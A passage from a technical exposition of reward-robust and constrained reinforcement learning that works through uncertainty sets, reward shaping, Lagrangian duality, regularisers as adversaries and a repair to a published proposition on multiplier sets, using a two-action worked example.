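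The distance from the best robust return provably shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n steps, provided that k lies strictly between 1 and infinity. Excluding k = 1 matters because the penalty then depends on the largest visit frequency, which has a kink wherever two pairs tie for the most visits. The optimum p = ½ in the last row of the table above is such a kink.

Their first experiment tests whether rectangular sets are too cautious. The agent knows the transitions and nominal reward of a small random MDP. For each of a range of values of α, they train one policy for an s-rectangular set with Euclidean radius α in every state and another for a coupled ball with a single radius α. At test time, they draw 1,000 reward functions from a normal distribution around the nominal one, with errors correlated across states and actions in a way the agent doesn't know. They compare the policies by their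 average return over the worst 5% of the draws. The coupled ball gave better results on this measure and was less sensitive to a poor choice of α.

Some of that difference in sensitivity follows from the definitions. At equal α, the rectangular set contains the coupled ball and is far larger when there are many states, so the same error in α matters more for the rectangular set. The coupled set's advantage in the best achievable tail return is more informative, although the correlated normal errors used in the test also suit a coupled set.

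The second experiment uses two simulated control tasks, Mountain Car, in which a car must climb a hill, and Ant, which has a four-legged robot. Gadot and colleagues add a zone in which the agent receives a penalty, and they keep the zone's range fixed in training but vary it in testing. They compare their method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, and with domain randomisation, which trains on many versions of the reward. Over ten random seeds, their method did best when the test zone differed greatly from the training zone, even though, unlike domain randomisation, it had not been trained on varied rewards.

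It also beat plain PPO under the nominal reward. No policy can have a higher nominal return than the nominal optimum, so PPO must have fallen short of that optimum. The penalty on concentrated visits evidently made learning easier, an effect the paper links to earlier work on regularisation. Some of the advantage under changed rewards may also come from easier learning rather than robustness, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

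### Reward differences that do not affect behaviour

In the two-action example, the worst error in the Euclidean ball lowered both rewards, by 0.94 and 0.34. A common fall in both rewards doesn't change which action is better, yet it uses up part of the adversary's budget. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, propose to remove such differences from the set. (The paper has the same four authors as the one that contains Proposition 1.)

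They start from potential-based reward shaping, an older technique for making a task easier to learn. The designer chooses a number Φ(s) for each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The flow equations show why this is harmless for a single reward function. Multiply the equation for each state by Φ(s), add them up, and the added term contributes

−(1−γ) Σ_s ρ(s)Φ(s)

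to the return of every policy. This depends on the starting distribution but not on the policy, so shaping never changes how two policies compare. In a problem with one state, shaping just adds the same constant to every action's reward.

Liu, Summa and colleagues group all reward functions that differ only by shaping and replace each group with one representative. They call this step projection and state that it leaves every policy's worst-case return unchanged. Their proof assumes the constant above is zero. They justify this by adding an artificial start state with Φ = 0, so that the reward on the first move absorbs the constant.

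Keeping track of the constant is essential because constants affect the worst case over several reward functions. In the earlier example with the Euclidean ball of radius 1, the reward of a minus the reward of b ranges from −0.81 to 2.01. If the representative of each group gives b a reward of 0 and the constant is dropped, the worst-case return is −0.81p and the best policy is p = 0. If instead the two rewards in each representative must average zero, the best policy without the constant is p = ½. Keeping the constant restores the original problem's answer, p ≈ 0.73, under either rule. In the paper's experiments, a neural network learns Φ, and an extra term in the training loss pushes the constant towards zero, so the equality holds only approximately.

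Sets that correspond to familiar policy regularisers avoid a search over reward functions. For entropy, the discrepancy of R from R̂ in a state is log Σ_a exp(R̂(s,a) − R(s,a)), and the set contains the reward functions whose discounted total discrepancy along the agent's path is within a limit. In the two-action example, with a limit of ε per step, the worst-case return is the nominal return plus the entropy of (p, 1−p), minus ε. The nominal reward has a discrepancy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so a smaller limit would exclude it. At ε = ln 2, the best policy is p ≈ 0.65 and the guarantee is about 0.74. The worst reward function lowers a's reward and raises b's, both to about 0.74.

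This explains entropy as robustness more convincingly than a set in which every reward goes up. But with several states, the total still depends on which states the policy visits, so the set changes with the policy. The regularised objective equals the worst-case return for the entropy and Kullback–Leibler regularisers, and is a lower bound on it for others.

Liu, Summa and colleagues compare training with and without projection in a small grid world, where they run the adversary explicitly with a Euclidean set. Without projection, a sizeable share of each adversary update amounted to shaping. With projection, that share was close to zero and the worst-case return settled clearly higher. Since projection is supposed to leave the best attainable value unchanged, the gain must come from a better search.

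PPO was trained with the entropy or Kullback–Leibler regulariser on eight larger tasks (five simulated locomotion and reaching tasks, two Atari games and a robotic hand). It was evaluated under the original reward, over five seeds. Projection raised the average return on every task, by 9% to 38% with entropy and by 12% to 108% with Kullback–Leibler. The largest gain was on HalfCheetah, a running task, where the return rose from 1,583 to 3,288.

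These gains are more likely to arise because the projected reward is easier to learn from than because the uncertainty set is better. Making a reward easier to learn from is the long-standing purpose of reward shaping. If projection preserves returns, the regularised objective is the same function of the policy with either reward, so its optimum is the same. These runs also have no explicit adversary whose updates could be wasted.

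A more direct test of robustness disturbs the reward during training so that moving backwards can be rewarded, then scores the policy on the original task. On Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, the return under the largest disturbance in the comparison was −260 without projection and −188 with it. Adding the removed shaping term back in steps of a quarter lowered the return each time, so the term itself does seem to cause the harm. A simpler projection that does not account for the shape of the uncertainty set scored −199, and its 95% interval overlaps with that of the full method, so matching the projection to the set may add little. Even the best of these policies largely failed at the task, since the baseline scored 2,862 without the disturbance.

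## Constrained RL: the set contains weights on the constraints

In constrained RL, the designer states limits instead of candidate rewards. The agent has a main cost c₀, which is the negative of the reward, and K further costs c₁, …, c_K, each with a limit τ_k. The problem is

min_λ ⟨c₀,λ⟩ subject to ⟨c_k,λ⟩ ≤ τ_k for k = 1, …, K,

where λ ranges over the occupancy polytope. Since the entries of λ sum to one, τ_k limits the discounted average cost per step. A designer who thinks in discounted totals has to multiply the limit by 1−γ, so with γ = 0.9 a limit of 2.5 on the total becomes a limit of 0.25 on the average. Many papers maximise a reward and require other rewards to stay above thresholds, which is the same problem with the signs reversed.

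Suppose the limit in the two-action example is 0.25. The expected cost is p, so the agent needs p ≤ 0.25, and the expected reward, 0.4 + 0.6p, rises with p. The best policy therefore chooses a with probability 0.25 and has an expected reward of 0.55. It has to randomise, because always choosing b earns only 0.4 and always choosing a has a cost of 1, four times the limit.

The common alternative is to give each cost a fixed weight and subtract the weighted costs from the reward. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, argue that this is a poor substitute because the designer must encode all the requirements in a single reward, and a weight has no straightforward relation to the cost that the final policy incurs. Tuning the weights can be as hard as solving the RL problem. With explicit limits, the designer states the acceptable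 cost, and solving the constrained problem determines the weights.

### The Lagrangian as a game

The weights enter through the Lagrangian, which adds to the main cost the weighted amount by which the policy exceeds each limit:

L(λ,ξ) = ⟨c₀,λ⟩ + Σ_k ξ_k (⟨c_k,λ⟩ − τ_k), with every ξ_k ≥ 0.

The weights ξ_k are called multipliers. Collecting the terms that contain λ gives

f_ξ(λ) = ⟨c₀ + Σ_k ξ_k c_k, λ⟩ − Σ_k ξ_k τ_k,

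so for any fixed ξ this is ordinary RL with a combined cost. The constant at the end doesn't affect which policy is best for that ξ. It does affect how one ξ compares with another, so it has to stay in the formula once an adversary chooses ξ.

Suppose first that the adversary may choose any non-negative weights. If the policy meets every limit, each bracket in the Lagrangian is zero or negative, so ξ = 0 is the adversary's best choice and the policy's worst case is its main cost ⟨c₀,λ⟩. If the policy breaks a limit, the adversary can raise the weight on that limit without bound, so the worst case is infinite. As long as some policy meets every limit, the agent will therefore pick the one with the lowest main cost among those that do. The game thus has the same value and the same optimal policies as the constrained problem. This argument works for any costs and any class of policies.

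### Proposition 2

Liu and colleagues require Ξ to be compact, but the set of all non-negative weight vectors is unbounded. Their Proposition 2 therefore restricts the adversary to a convex, compact set Ξ of non-negative vectors that contains at least one optimal multiplier. An optimal multiplier ξ* is a weight vector that maximises the dual function g(ξ) = min_λ L(λ,ξ), the lowest cost the agent can reach if the adversary chooses ξ first. The proposition also assumes Slater's condition, that some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit. Under these assumptions, they claim that the constrained problem is equivalent to min_θ max_(ξ∈Ξ) f_ξ(λ_θ).

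Let P* be the optimal main cost in the constrained problem. The value of the smaller game cannot be higher than P*, because the adversary has fewer options than before. It cannot be lower than P* either, since the adversary can always play ξ*, and then

min_λ max_(ξ∈Ξ) L(λ,ξ) ≥ min_λ L(λ,ξ*) = g(ξ*) = P*.

The last equality is strong duality (a zero duality gap), meaning that the best the adversary can do by moving first equals the constrained optimum, P*. The smaller game therefore has value P*. Any optimal policy of the constrained problem is also optimal in this game, because its worst case is at most its main cost, P*.

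The argument so far does not prove the converse. Other policies, including ones that break the limits, might also reach the value P* in the smaller game. The printed proof has the same gap. Liu and colleagues write the constrained problem as a game over all non-negative weights, note that Slater's condition bounds the optimal multipliers, and conclude that restricting the adversary to Ξ leaves the optimal value unchanged. That conclusion is correct, but it shows only that the optimal values are equal, while the proposition claims that the problems are equivalent.

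(In another part of the appendix, where they relate their algorithm to earlier methods for constrained RL, Ξ is the full set of non-negative vectors. The equivalence is then exact, but the set violates their own compactness assumption.)

### Why the duality gap is zero

With a single constraint, strong duality is easiest to see by varying the limit τ and tracking V(τ), the best reward available under that limit. In the two-action example, V(τ) is 0.4 + 0.6τ for τ between 0 and 1, and 1 for higher limits.

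A fixed multiplier ξ gives the upper bound max_λ [reward − ξ(cost − τ)] on V(τ). This bound is the height at τ of the lowest line with slope ξ that lies nowhere below the graph of V. The dual problem minimizes this height over ξ. If V is concave, some line touches the graph at τ, and the minimum equals V(τ). If the graph has a dent at τ, every such line passes above it there, and the duality gap is the difference between the smallest height and V(τ).

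In the example, the touching line at τ = 0.25 has slope 0.6, so the optimal multiplier is 0.6. This is the rate at which the best reward rises as the limit is relaxed, so moving the limit from 0.25 to 0.26 would raise the best reward by 0.006.

Paternain and colleagues prove that V is concave for any bounded rewards and costs, with any number of constraints. Given two sets of limits and an optimal policy for each, the average of the two policies' occupancy measures also belongs to some policy, because the set of occupancy measures is convex. Rewards and costs are linear in the measure, so this new policy has the average reward and the average costs. It therefore meets the average of the two sets of limits, and V there is at least the average of the two values. Together with Slater's condition, concavity implies a zero duality gap. The result for finite problems is older. *Convergence and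 Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) traces it to Altman's 1999 work on constrained MDPs. The 2019 proof by Paternain and colleagues also covers continuous states and actions.

Slater's condition keeps τ away from the left end of the graph, where the touching line could be vertical and no finite multiplier would be optimal. In a finite MDP, a finite optimal multiplier exists even at the left end, because the constrained problem is a linear program and V is piecewise linear. If the limit in the example is 0, only p = 0 meets it, so Slater's condition fails. The gap is still zero, but every ξ ≥ 0.6 is an optimal multiplier, so the optimal multipliers are no longer bounded.

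The policy class matters more than Slater's condition here. If the agent can use only p = 0 or p = 1 and the limit is again 0.25, only p = 0 meets the limit, so the best reward is 0.4. V is now a step function, equal to 0.4 for limits below 1 and to 1 for limits of 1 or more. Among the lines that never fall below V, the lowest at τ = 0.25 runs from 0.4 at τ = 0 to 1 at τ = 1, and its height at 0.25 is 0.55. The gap is therefore 0.55 − 0.4 = 0.15, even though p = 0 satisfies Slater's condition by a wide margin.

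Proposition 2 needs the same extra premise as the minimax theorem, that the parameterisation can represent every policy. The proposition is stated for policies with parameters θ but doesn't mention the policy class. With only the two deterministic policies and Ξ = [0, 0.6], the set contains the optimal multiplier, but the agent picks p = 1 and the game has value −0.55 instead of −0.4, so even the equality of values fails.

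Neural networks satisfy this premise only approximately. Paternain and colleagues call a parameterisation ε-universal if, for every policy, it contains one whose action probabilities differ by at most ε in total in each state. They show that the two policies' occupancy measures differ by at most ε/(1−γ) in total. If every reward is between −1 and 1, the expected reward per step changes by no more than this amount. The duality gap therefore becomes small for a rich enough network, but how rich it must be depends on the horizon. With γ = 0.99, an ε of 0.001 allows a difference of 0.1, which is not small if the limit is 0.25. The theorem concerns which policies the network can represent, and doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

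The argument also requires a fixed transition rule, because the average of two occupancy measures is itself an occupancy measure only if both come from the same environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the gap is zero when the transition probabilities are known and positive when they are uncertain.

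### How large an optimal multiplier can be

To choose a set that contains an optimal multiplier, the designer has to know roughly where one lies. Slater's condition provides a bound. Let λ̄ be the occupancy measure of a policy that satisfies every limit with room to spare, and let m be its smallest slack, that is, the smallest value of τ_k − ⟨c_k,λ̄⟩. Since ξ* is optimal and the duality gap is zero,

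P* = min_λ L(λ,ξ*) ≤ L(λ̄,ξ*) ≤ ⟨c₀,λ̄⟩ − m Σ_k ξ*_k.

The last step holds because each bracket in L(λ̄,ξ*) is at most −m. Rearranging gives

Σ_k ξ*_k ≤ (⟨c₀,λ̄⟩ − P*) / m.

The numerator is how much worse the Slater policy is than the optimum. Intuitively, very large multipliers would make slack so valuable that the Slater policy would beat the optimum. Ding and colleagues prove the bound for one constraint. They omit the factor 1−γ from their values, which doesn't change the bound because the factor would scale the numerator and the slack equally.

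In the two-action example, always choosing b is a Slater policy with reward 0.4 and slack 0.25. The optimal reward is 0.55, so the bound is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6, which equals the optimal multiplier. Other Slater policies give the same bound. For example, the policy p = 0.1 has reward 0.46 and slack 0.15, and 0.09/0.15 = 0.6. The bound is tight here because every policy has the same Lagrangian at ξ = 0.6, so the inequalities above are equalities. With more actions or states, the bound is usually loose.

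The designer doesn't know P* in advance but can replace it with any upper bound, such as the optimum without constraints, which ordinary RL can find. In the example the unconstrained agent earns 1, which gives (1 − 0.4)/0.25 = 2.4. If all expected rewards lie between 0 and 1, the numerator is at most 1 and the bound simplifies to 1/m, which is 4 here. This form appears in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024). *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) uses 2/m for a problem with slightly tightened limits, which follows from the same argument if the tightening uses up at most half of the slack.

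All these bounds require a known policy with known slack. Ding and colleagues consider this condition mild, because designers usually know of some strictly feasible policy. That is plausible for a robot that can stand still. But when the limit is close to the lowest cost that any policy can achieve, m is tiny and the bound is huge, even if the multiplier itself is moderate. With a limit of 0.001 in the example, 1/m is 1,000, while the optimal multiplier is still 0.6.

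The derivation also works for nearly optimal multipliers. If g(ξ) is at least P* − δ, the same steps bound the sum of the multipliers by (⟨c₀,λ̄⟩ − P* + δ)/m. This bound is useful because an algorithm never finds ξ* exactly, and *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (2020) includes it as a lemma. For δ = 0.05 in the example, the bound is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8.

### The same value with different policies

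The example is small enough to test Proposition 2 directly. With the limit 0.25, the utility is

f_ξ(p) = −(0.4 + 0.6p) + ξ(p − 0.25).

If Ξ = [0, M], the adversary chooses ξ = 0 when p is below the limit and ξ = M when p is above it, so the robust envelope is

Γ(p) = −(0.4 + 0.6p) + M·max(0, p − 0.25).

Up to p = 0.25, the envelope falls at rate 0.6. Beyond that, its slope is M − 0.6, so the result depends on whether M is below, equal to, or above the optimal multiplier. The table also includes two sets that leave out zero.

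| Set of multipliers Ξ | Contains 0.6? | Optimal value | Optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5] | no | −0.625 | p = 1 |
| {0.6} | yes | −0.55 | every p from 0 to 1 |
| [0, 0.6] | yes | −0.55 | every p from 0.25 to 1 |
| [0.6, 1] | yes | −0.55 | every p from 0 to 0.25 |
| [0, 1] | yes | −0.55 | p = 0.25 |

The true constrained problem has value −0.55 and the single solution p = 0.25. Every set that contains 0.6 gives the correct value, as the proof shows, but only [0, 1] makes p = 0.25 the unique optimal policy. All four sets satisfy the assumptions of Proposition 2. A set that contains an optimal multiplier therefore preserves the optimal value and keeps the constrained solution optimal, but other policies may be optimal too.

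The extra solutions for [0, 0.6] are the dangerous ones because they exceed the limit. At p = 1, the agent has reward 1 and cost 1, so it exceeds the limit by 0.75. The adversary's penalty is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, which equals the reward the agent gained by going from p = 0.25 to p = 1. The objective is therefore the same whether the agent respects the limit or ignores it completely. An algorithm that starts anywhere between these two values of p has no slope to follow and can stay where it is. Someone who monitors only the objective value would see −0.55 and wrongly conclude that the constrained problem had been solved.

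The set [0.6, 1] produces a milder failure. The adversary cannot choose a weight below 0.6, so a policy with slack receives a credit of at least 0.6 per unit. At p = 0, the credit is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, which makes up for the lost reward. The agent respects the limit but may get a reward of only 0.4.

With {0.6}, both problems occur together. A designer who computes the optimal multiplier and then trains on a fixed weighted reward would face this case. After the penalty, action a has reward 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, the same as action b. With a slightly lower weight the agent always chooses a, and with a slightly higher one it always chooses b. No fixed weight makes p = 0.25 the only optimum, just as no fixed reward did for entropy.

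Paternain and colleagues write that solving the dual gives the solution of the constrained problem, because the duality gap is zero. This is right for the value, but a best response to ξ* need not be the constrained optimum, as with worst objectives in general. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which is about the limits of learning from weighted rewards, makes the related point that nonconvexity does not cause these limits, since the duality gap is zero despite the nonconvexity.

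### How far the set must reach

The missing premise is that Ξ contains the multiplier ξ* and every non-negative vector close to it. Under this premise, the robust problem and the constrained problem have exactly the same optimal policies.

To see why, let λ be optimal in the robust problem. Its worst case over Ξ is P*, so L(λ,ξ) ≤ P* for every ξ in Ξ. By strong duality, L(λ,ξ*) ≥ P*. So ξ* is a worst case for λ, and the adversary cannot gain by moving slightly away from it. The Lagrangian is linear in each ξ_k, with slope ⟨c_k,λ⟩ − τ_k, the amount by which λ exceeds the limit τ_k. If λ exceeded a limit, the adversary would gain by raising ξ_k slightly, so λ must meet every limit. If λ left slack in a constraint with ξ*_k > 0, the adversary would gain by lowering ξ_k slightly, so λ must meet that limit exactly. Every term ξ*_k(⟨c_k,λ⟩ − τ_k) is therefore zero, which leaves ⟨c₀,λ⟩ = P*, so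 the policy is feasible and has the optimal cost.

In the table, {0.6} contains no weights above or below 0.6, [0, 0.6] contains none above it, and [0.6, 1] contains none below it. The interval [0.5, 1] would work as well as [0, 1], even though it excludes zero.

The most convenient choice is the set of all non-negative vectors whose entries add up to at most M. The adversary then puts the whole weight M on the limit that the policy exceeds most, or chooses zero if the policy exceeds none, and the envelope is

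Γ = ⟨c₀,λ⟩ + M·max(0, largest violation).

In optimisation theory, this penalty is called exact if its minimisers coincide with the constrained solutions for some finite M. By the argument above, it is exact whenever M > Σ_k ξ*_k. If the adversary instead picks each weight separately between 0 and M, the penalty applies to the sum of the violations, and M only has to exceed the largest multiplier.

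So Proposition 2 needs only a small repair. Liu and colleagues' example of a "sufficiently large" set is of the kind just described, and it satisfies the stronger premise as long as M is strictly greater than the sum of the multipliers. A designer can ensure this by choosing M above the Slater bound. In the two-action example, the version of the bound that uses the unconstrained optimum was 2.4, so Ξ = [0, 2.5] is certain to give p = 0.25. The designer can work this out before solving the constrained problem.

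It is sensible to set the cap M well above the sum of the multipliers. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* bounds how far an approximate solution can exceed the limits, and the denominator of that bound is the difference between the cap and the sum, so the bound loosens as the difference shrinks. Ding and colleagues assume a penalty weight of at least twice the optimal multiplier for their result on violations. However, a very large M loosens the error bounds for gradient methods, which grow with the diameter of Ξ.

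A larger set can compensate for a restricted policy class. When the agent could use only p = 0 or p = 1, the duality gap was 0.15 and Ξ = [0, 0.6] led to p = 1. With Ξ = [0, M], the worst case is −1 + 0.75M for p = 1 and −0.4 for p = 0, so the agent switches to p = 0, the correct answer, once M exceeds 0.8. This threshold is the reward gained per unit of violation, 0.6/0.75. The duality gap is still 0.15, but the agent moves first in the robust problem, so it chooses correctly if M is large enough. The Slater bound no longer gives the required size of M, because its derivation relies on strong duality.

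In practice, the cap on the multiplier is often just a setting in the code. In their language model safety experiment, Liu and colleagues keep the multiplier between 0 and ξ_max, but they don't give a value for ξ_max in their list of hyperparameters. Whether the problem they solved has the same solutions as the constrained problem depends on that value.

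## Which other objectives are worst cases over reward functions

Constrained RL is itself a form of reward-robust RL. The only obstacle is the constant −ξτ in its utility, because an expected reward ⟨R,λ⟩ has no constant term. But the entries of λ sum to one, so a reward function that pays τ for every state-action pair has expected reward τ under every policy. With reward r, cost c and a single limit τ, this gives

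f_ξ(λ) = −⟨r,λ⟩ + ξ(⟨c,λ⟩ − τ) = −⟨r − ξ(c − τ), λ⟩.

The constrained problem is therefore a worst case over the reward functions r − ξ(c − τ), one for each ξ in Ξ. Each function subtracts ξ from r for every unit by which a pair's cost exceeds τ, and adds ξ for every unit by which the cost falls below τ.

Take the two-action example with the limit 0.25 and Ξ = [0, 1]. The reward set is the segment from (1, 0.4), at ξ = 0, to (0.25, 0.65), at ξ = 1. The endpoints give returns of 0.4 + 0.6p and 0.65 − 0.4p. The lower of the two peaks where the lines cross, at p = 0.25, with value 0.55, which is the constrained solution. (As with Proposition 2, this needs a set that extends past the optimal multiplier on both sides.)

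This reward set is coupled, because one multiplier moves the rewards in all states together. The coupling makes the limit apply to the total cost. In the smallest s-rectangular set that contains this reward set, the adversary has a separate multiplier for each state, so the agent is penalized in any state where its average cost exceeds τ, even if lower costs in other states offset the excess. The smallest (s,a)-rectangular set is even stricter. In the example, it lets a's reward fall to 0.25 while b's stays at 0.4, so the best policy becomes p = 0. A method built for rectangular sets would therefore solve a stricter problem than the designer posed.

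### Any convex utility is the maximum of its tangents

The same trick works for far more than constraints. A tangent to a smooth convex function never rises above the function and touches it at the point of tangency. So

f(λ) = max_μ [f(μ) + ⟨∇f(μ), λ − μ⟩],

where μ runs over the occupancy measures and the maximum is at μ = λ. Each tangent is linear in λ plus a constant. Folding the constant into the reward, as before, gives

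R_μ = −∇f(μ) + ⟨∇f(μ),μ⟩ − f(μ), and f(λ) = max_μ −⟨R_μ,λ⟩.

If the gradients of f are bounded, so are these reward functions. Adding their mixtures and limit points makes the set convex and compact without changing the worst case, because the return is linear in the reward. Minimising f is then reward-robust RL in the sense of Proposition 1. Conversely, the worst case over any compact reward set, written as a cost, is convex in λ with bounded slopes, so the two classes of objectives are the same.

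Imitation can be written as a worst case over reward functions. Suppose a demonstrator picks action a with probability 0.3, and an agent that picks a with probability p minimises |p − 0.3|. The tangents of this loss are p − 0.3 and 0.3 − p. Negating them gives the expected rewards for two reward functions, (−0.7, 0.3) and (0.7, −0.3), with the reward for a listed first. At p = 0.3 the expected reward is zero under both, and at any other p it is negative under one of them.

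Zahavy and colleagues obtain the same game from Fenchel duality, which labels a tangent by its slope y instead of the point where it touches. The conjugate f*(y) = max_x [⟨y,x⟩ − f(x)] records how far the tangent must sit below the line ⟨y,λ⟩, so that

f(λ) = max_y [⟨y,λ⟩ − f*(y)].

They keep f*(y) as a separate penalty on the adversary, and including it in the reward gives f*(y) − y. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) builds the adversary's set from the same gradients and connects it to mean-field games, in which each member of a large population has a reward that depends on what the whole population does. In the mean-field view, there is one reward function, −∇f(λ), which changes with the visit frequencies.

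Zahavy and colleagues extend the construction to constraints g(λ) ≤ 0 with g convex, such as a minimum level of exploration. The product of a multiplier and a slope is not jointly concave in the two, but this causes no problem if the adversary chooses the product itself as a variable. In the two-action example, suppose the agent maximises the original reward and must keep the entropy of its actions at or above 0.562. The best policy is p = 0.75, with multiplier 0.546, and the worst reward function gives 0.85 for either action, which is also the agent's expected reward.

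### Entropy

For the entropy H(λ) = −Σ λ(s,a) log λ(s,a), most of the terms in R_μ cancel, which leaves

H(λ) = min_μ ⟨−log μ, λ⟩.

The difference between ⟨−log μ,λ⟩ and H(λ) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from λ to μ, which is never negative and is zero at μ = λ. The adversary therefore minimizes the return by setting μ = λ, which gives low rewards to the pairs the agent visits often. For example, if λ = (0.25, 0.75) and μ = (0.5, 0.5), both rewards are 0.693 and so is the return. If μ = (0.1, 0.9), the rewards are 2.303 and 0.105, and the return is 0.655. At μ = λ, the rewards are 1.386 and 0.288, and the return is 0.562, which is the entropy of λ.

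These rewards grow without bound as an entry of μ approaches zero, so the set is not compact. Entropy also violates Liu and colleagues' assumption that gradients are bounded. Requiring every entry of μ to be at least 0.01 fixes both problems and changes the objective only slightly. In the two-action example, the worst case still equals the entropy for p between 0.01 and 0.99, and at p = 0 it is 0.01 instead of 0.

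Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove the duality for any concave objective that the agent maximises, and add that the optimal policy is also optimal for the worst-case reward function. They find it striking that a policy trained on some other objective is always optimal for some reward. This is consistent with the theorem of Zahavy and colleagues that some convex objectives cannot be replaced by any fixed reward, because a policy can be optimal for a reward without being the only optimal one. For entropy, the worst-case reward is (0.693, 0.693), under which every p is optimal, so maximising that reward does not single out p = ½.

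Policies often tie under the worst-case reward. Husain and colleagues show that, under a technical condition on the conjugate, this reward has the form V(s) − γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a)V(s′) for some function V of the state. This is potential-based shaping with no task reward, so every policy earns the same return under it.

### Regularisers and the size of their reward sets

A regularised agent keeps a given reward r and subtracts a convex penalty εΩ(λ). Husain and colleagues' theorem then turns the problem into

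min_R [max_λ ⟨R,λ⟩ + εΩ*((r − R)/ε)].

Here the adversary may choose any reward function, but the second term makes it pay for moving away from r. A designer who wants to know which reward errors the policy can withstand needs a set rather than a price. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, supply one. Suppose the penalty is the KL divergence from the agent's policy to a reference policy π₀, averaged over visited states and multiplied by 1/β. Let δ(s,a) be the amount by which the adversary lowers a reward. The set then contains the changes that satisfy

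Σ_a π₀(a|s) exp(βδ(s,a)) ≤ 1

in each state. If the adversary lowers one reward, it must raise another in the same state. Under any reward function in the set, the policy earns at least its regularised objective. The worst change is δ(s,a) = (1/β) log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)), so rewards fall for actions that the agent takes more often than the reference policy does. In a grid world with a reward of 5 at a goal and −1 for stepping in water, the worst change next to the goal lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the rewards for the moves up and down, towards the water.

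In the two-action example with a uniform reference and β = 1, this set is identical to the entropy set of Liu, Summa and colleagues with limit ln 2, so the best policy is again p ≈ 0.65, with a guarantee of 0.74. With several states, their set changes with the policy, whereas the condition above applies state by state and does not involve the agent's policy. This is a fixed, s-rectangular set, so it gives KL regularisation a proper place in the common form. (It is unbounded upwards, and needs the same trimming as entropy.)

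Stronger regularisation, meaning a smaller β, enlarges the set. With two actions and a uniform reference, the adversary can lower a's reward by almost (ln 2)/β, which is 0.07 for β = 10, 0.69 for β = 1 and 6.9 for β = 0.1. The guarantees for these three values of β are 0.93, 0.74 and 0.70.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, use entropy itself, with no reference policy. With two actions, this adds (ln 2)/β to the objective and does not change the best policy. But the condition on the adversary becomes Σ_a exp(βδ(s,a)) ≤ 1, and the resulting set, like the entropy set of Derman and colleagues, contains only raised rewards and excludes the original reward. The set also shrinks as regularisation gets stronger, and Brekelmans and colleagues report that Eysenbach and Levine inferred from this that more regularisation may give less robust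 policies.

The disagreement comes entirely from the added constant. For β = 1, the entropy objective is 0.74 + 0.69 = 1.44 at the optimum. This is more than the original reward for either action, so the original reward is not among those under which the agent receives at least 1.44. Both sets are correct, but each has its own guaranteed level, so comparing the sets without the levels is misleading. Brekelmans and colleagues' choice is more useful because a designer wants a set that includes the original reward.

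*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the duality to language models. It scores the distribution of a model's final answers with a convex function, and turns the problem into a game against a distribution q over answers. The objective also includes a KL penalty towards the original model, which makes the best response to a given q unique. In that response, each output's probability is proportional to its original probability times the probability of its answer under q. With linear rewards alone, several policies are often tied as the best response to the worst case.

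### What the general framework adds

Liu and colleagues write that their framework "strictly generalizes" RL with general utility, which has a single fixed utility, and they present reward-robust RL as a linear special case. The framework does strictly generalize how problems are written down, but the claim is too strong when applied to objectives.

For any family f_ξ and any set Ξ, the worst case max_ξ f_ξ(λ) is a function of λ, and so is a general utility. The robust problem is then an ordinary general-utility problem with a single, perhaps awkward, utility. Requiring general utilities to be smooth would exclude only some of these worst cases. A maximum of smooth functions can have kinks, but it has none when f is strongly concave in ξ, as in their first convergence theorem, because the worst ξ then varies smoothly with λ.

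The objective is again a worst case over reward functions as long as f is convex in λ, which both of the paper's convergence theorems assume. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so the tangent argument applies, and the reward set contains the tangents of every f_ξ. The argument doesn't require concavity in ξ, so it covers even the paper's "nonconcave" example.

In that example, an agent explores so as to cover all directions of a feature space. Each state-action pair has a feature vector φ(s,a), and the agent maximises the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix Σ λ(s,a) φ(s,a)φ(s,a)ᵀ. The smallest eigenvalue of such a matrix is

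min_(‖v‖=1) Σ_(s,a) λ(s,a) (v·φ(s,a))²,

so each direction v names a reward function, (v·φ(s,a))², and the objective is already a worst case before anyone adds uncertainty. Liu and colleagues then let the features drift, with φ_ξ = W_ξψ for a known base vector ψ and an uncertain matrix W_ξ. This only adds more rewards of the same kind.

In a small example, action a has the feature (w, 0), action b has the feature (0, 1), and the policy chooses a with probability p. The smallest eigenvalue is then the lower of w²p and 1−p. If w = 1, the best policy is p = ½. If w can range from 0.5 to 1, the worst case is w = 0.5, and the agent maximizes the lower of 0.25p and 1−p by choosing p = 0.8. The utility is not concave in w. At p = 0.7, it falls from −0.175 to −0.3 as w rises and then stays flat. Even so, for every p, the worst case over w equals the worst case over just two reward functions, (0.25,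 0) and (0, 1).

So in the convex case, the framework adds no objectives beyond those expressible with λ, but it allows a more natural description of the set. A designer worried about a drifting sensor can give a range for w, but would be unlikely to think of listing squared projections as candidate rewards. The label ξ may also need far fewer numbers than a reward for every state-action pair, and the set of all mixtures of the rewards may have no short description.

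### Minimax regret

Minimax regret shows how much the description can matter. The regret of a policy under a reward function R is the return it gives up compared with the best policy for that same R. The agent minimises the largest regret over the set, so the utility is

f_R(λ) = max_ν ⟨R,ν⟩ − ⟨R,λ⟩,

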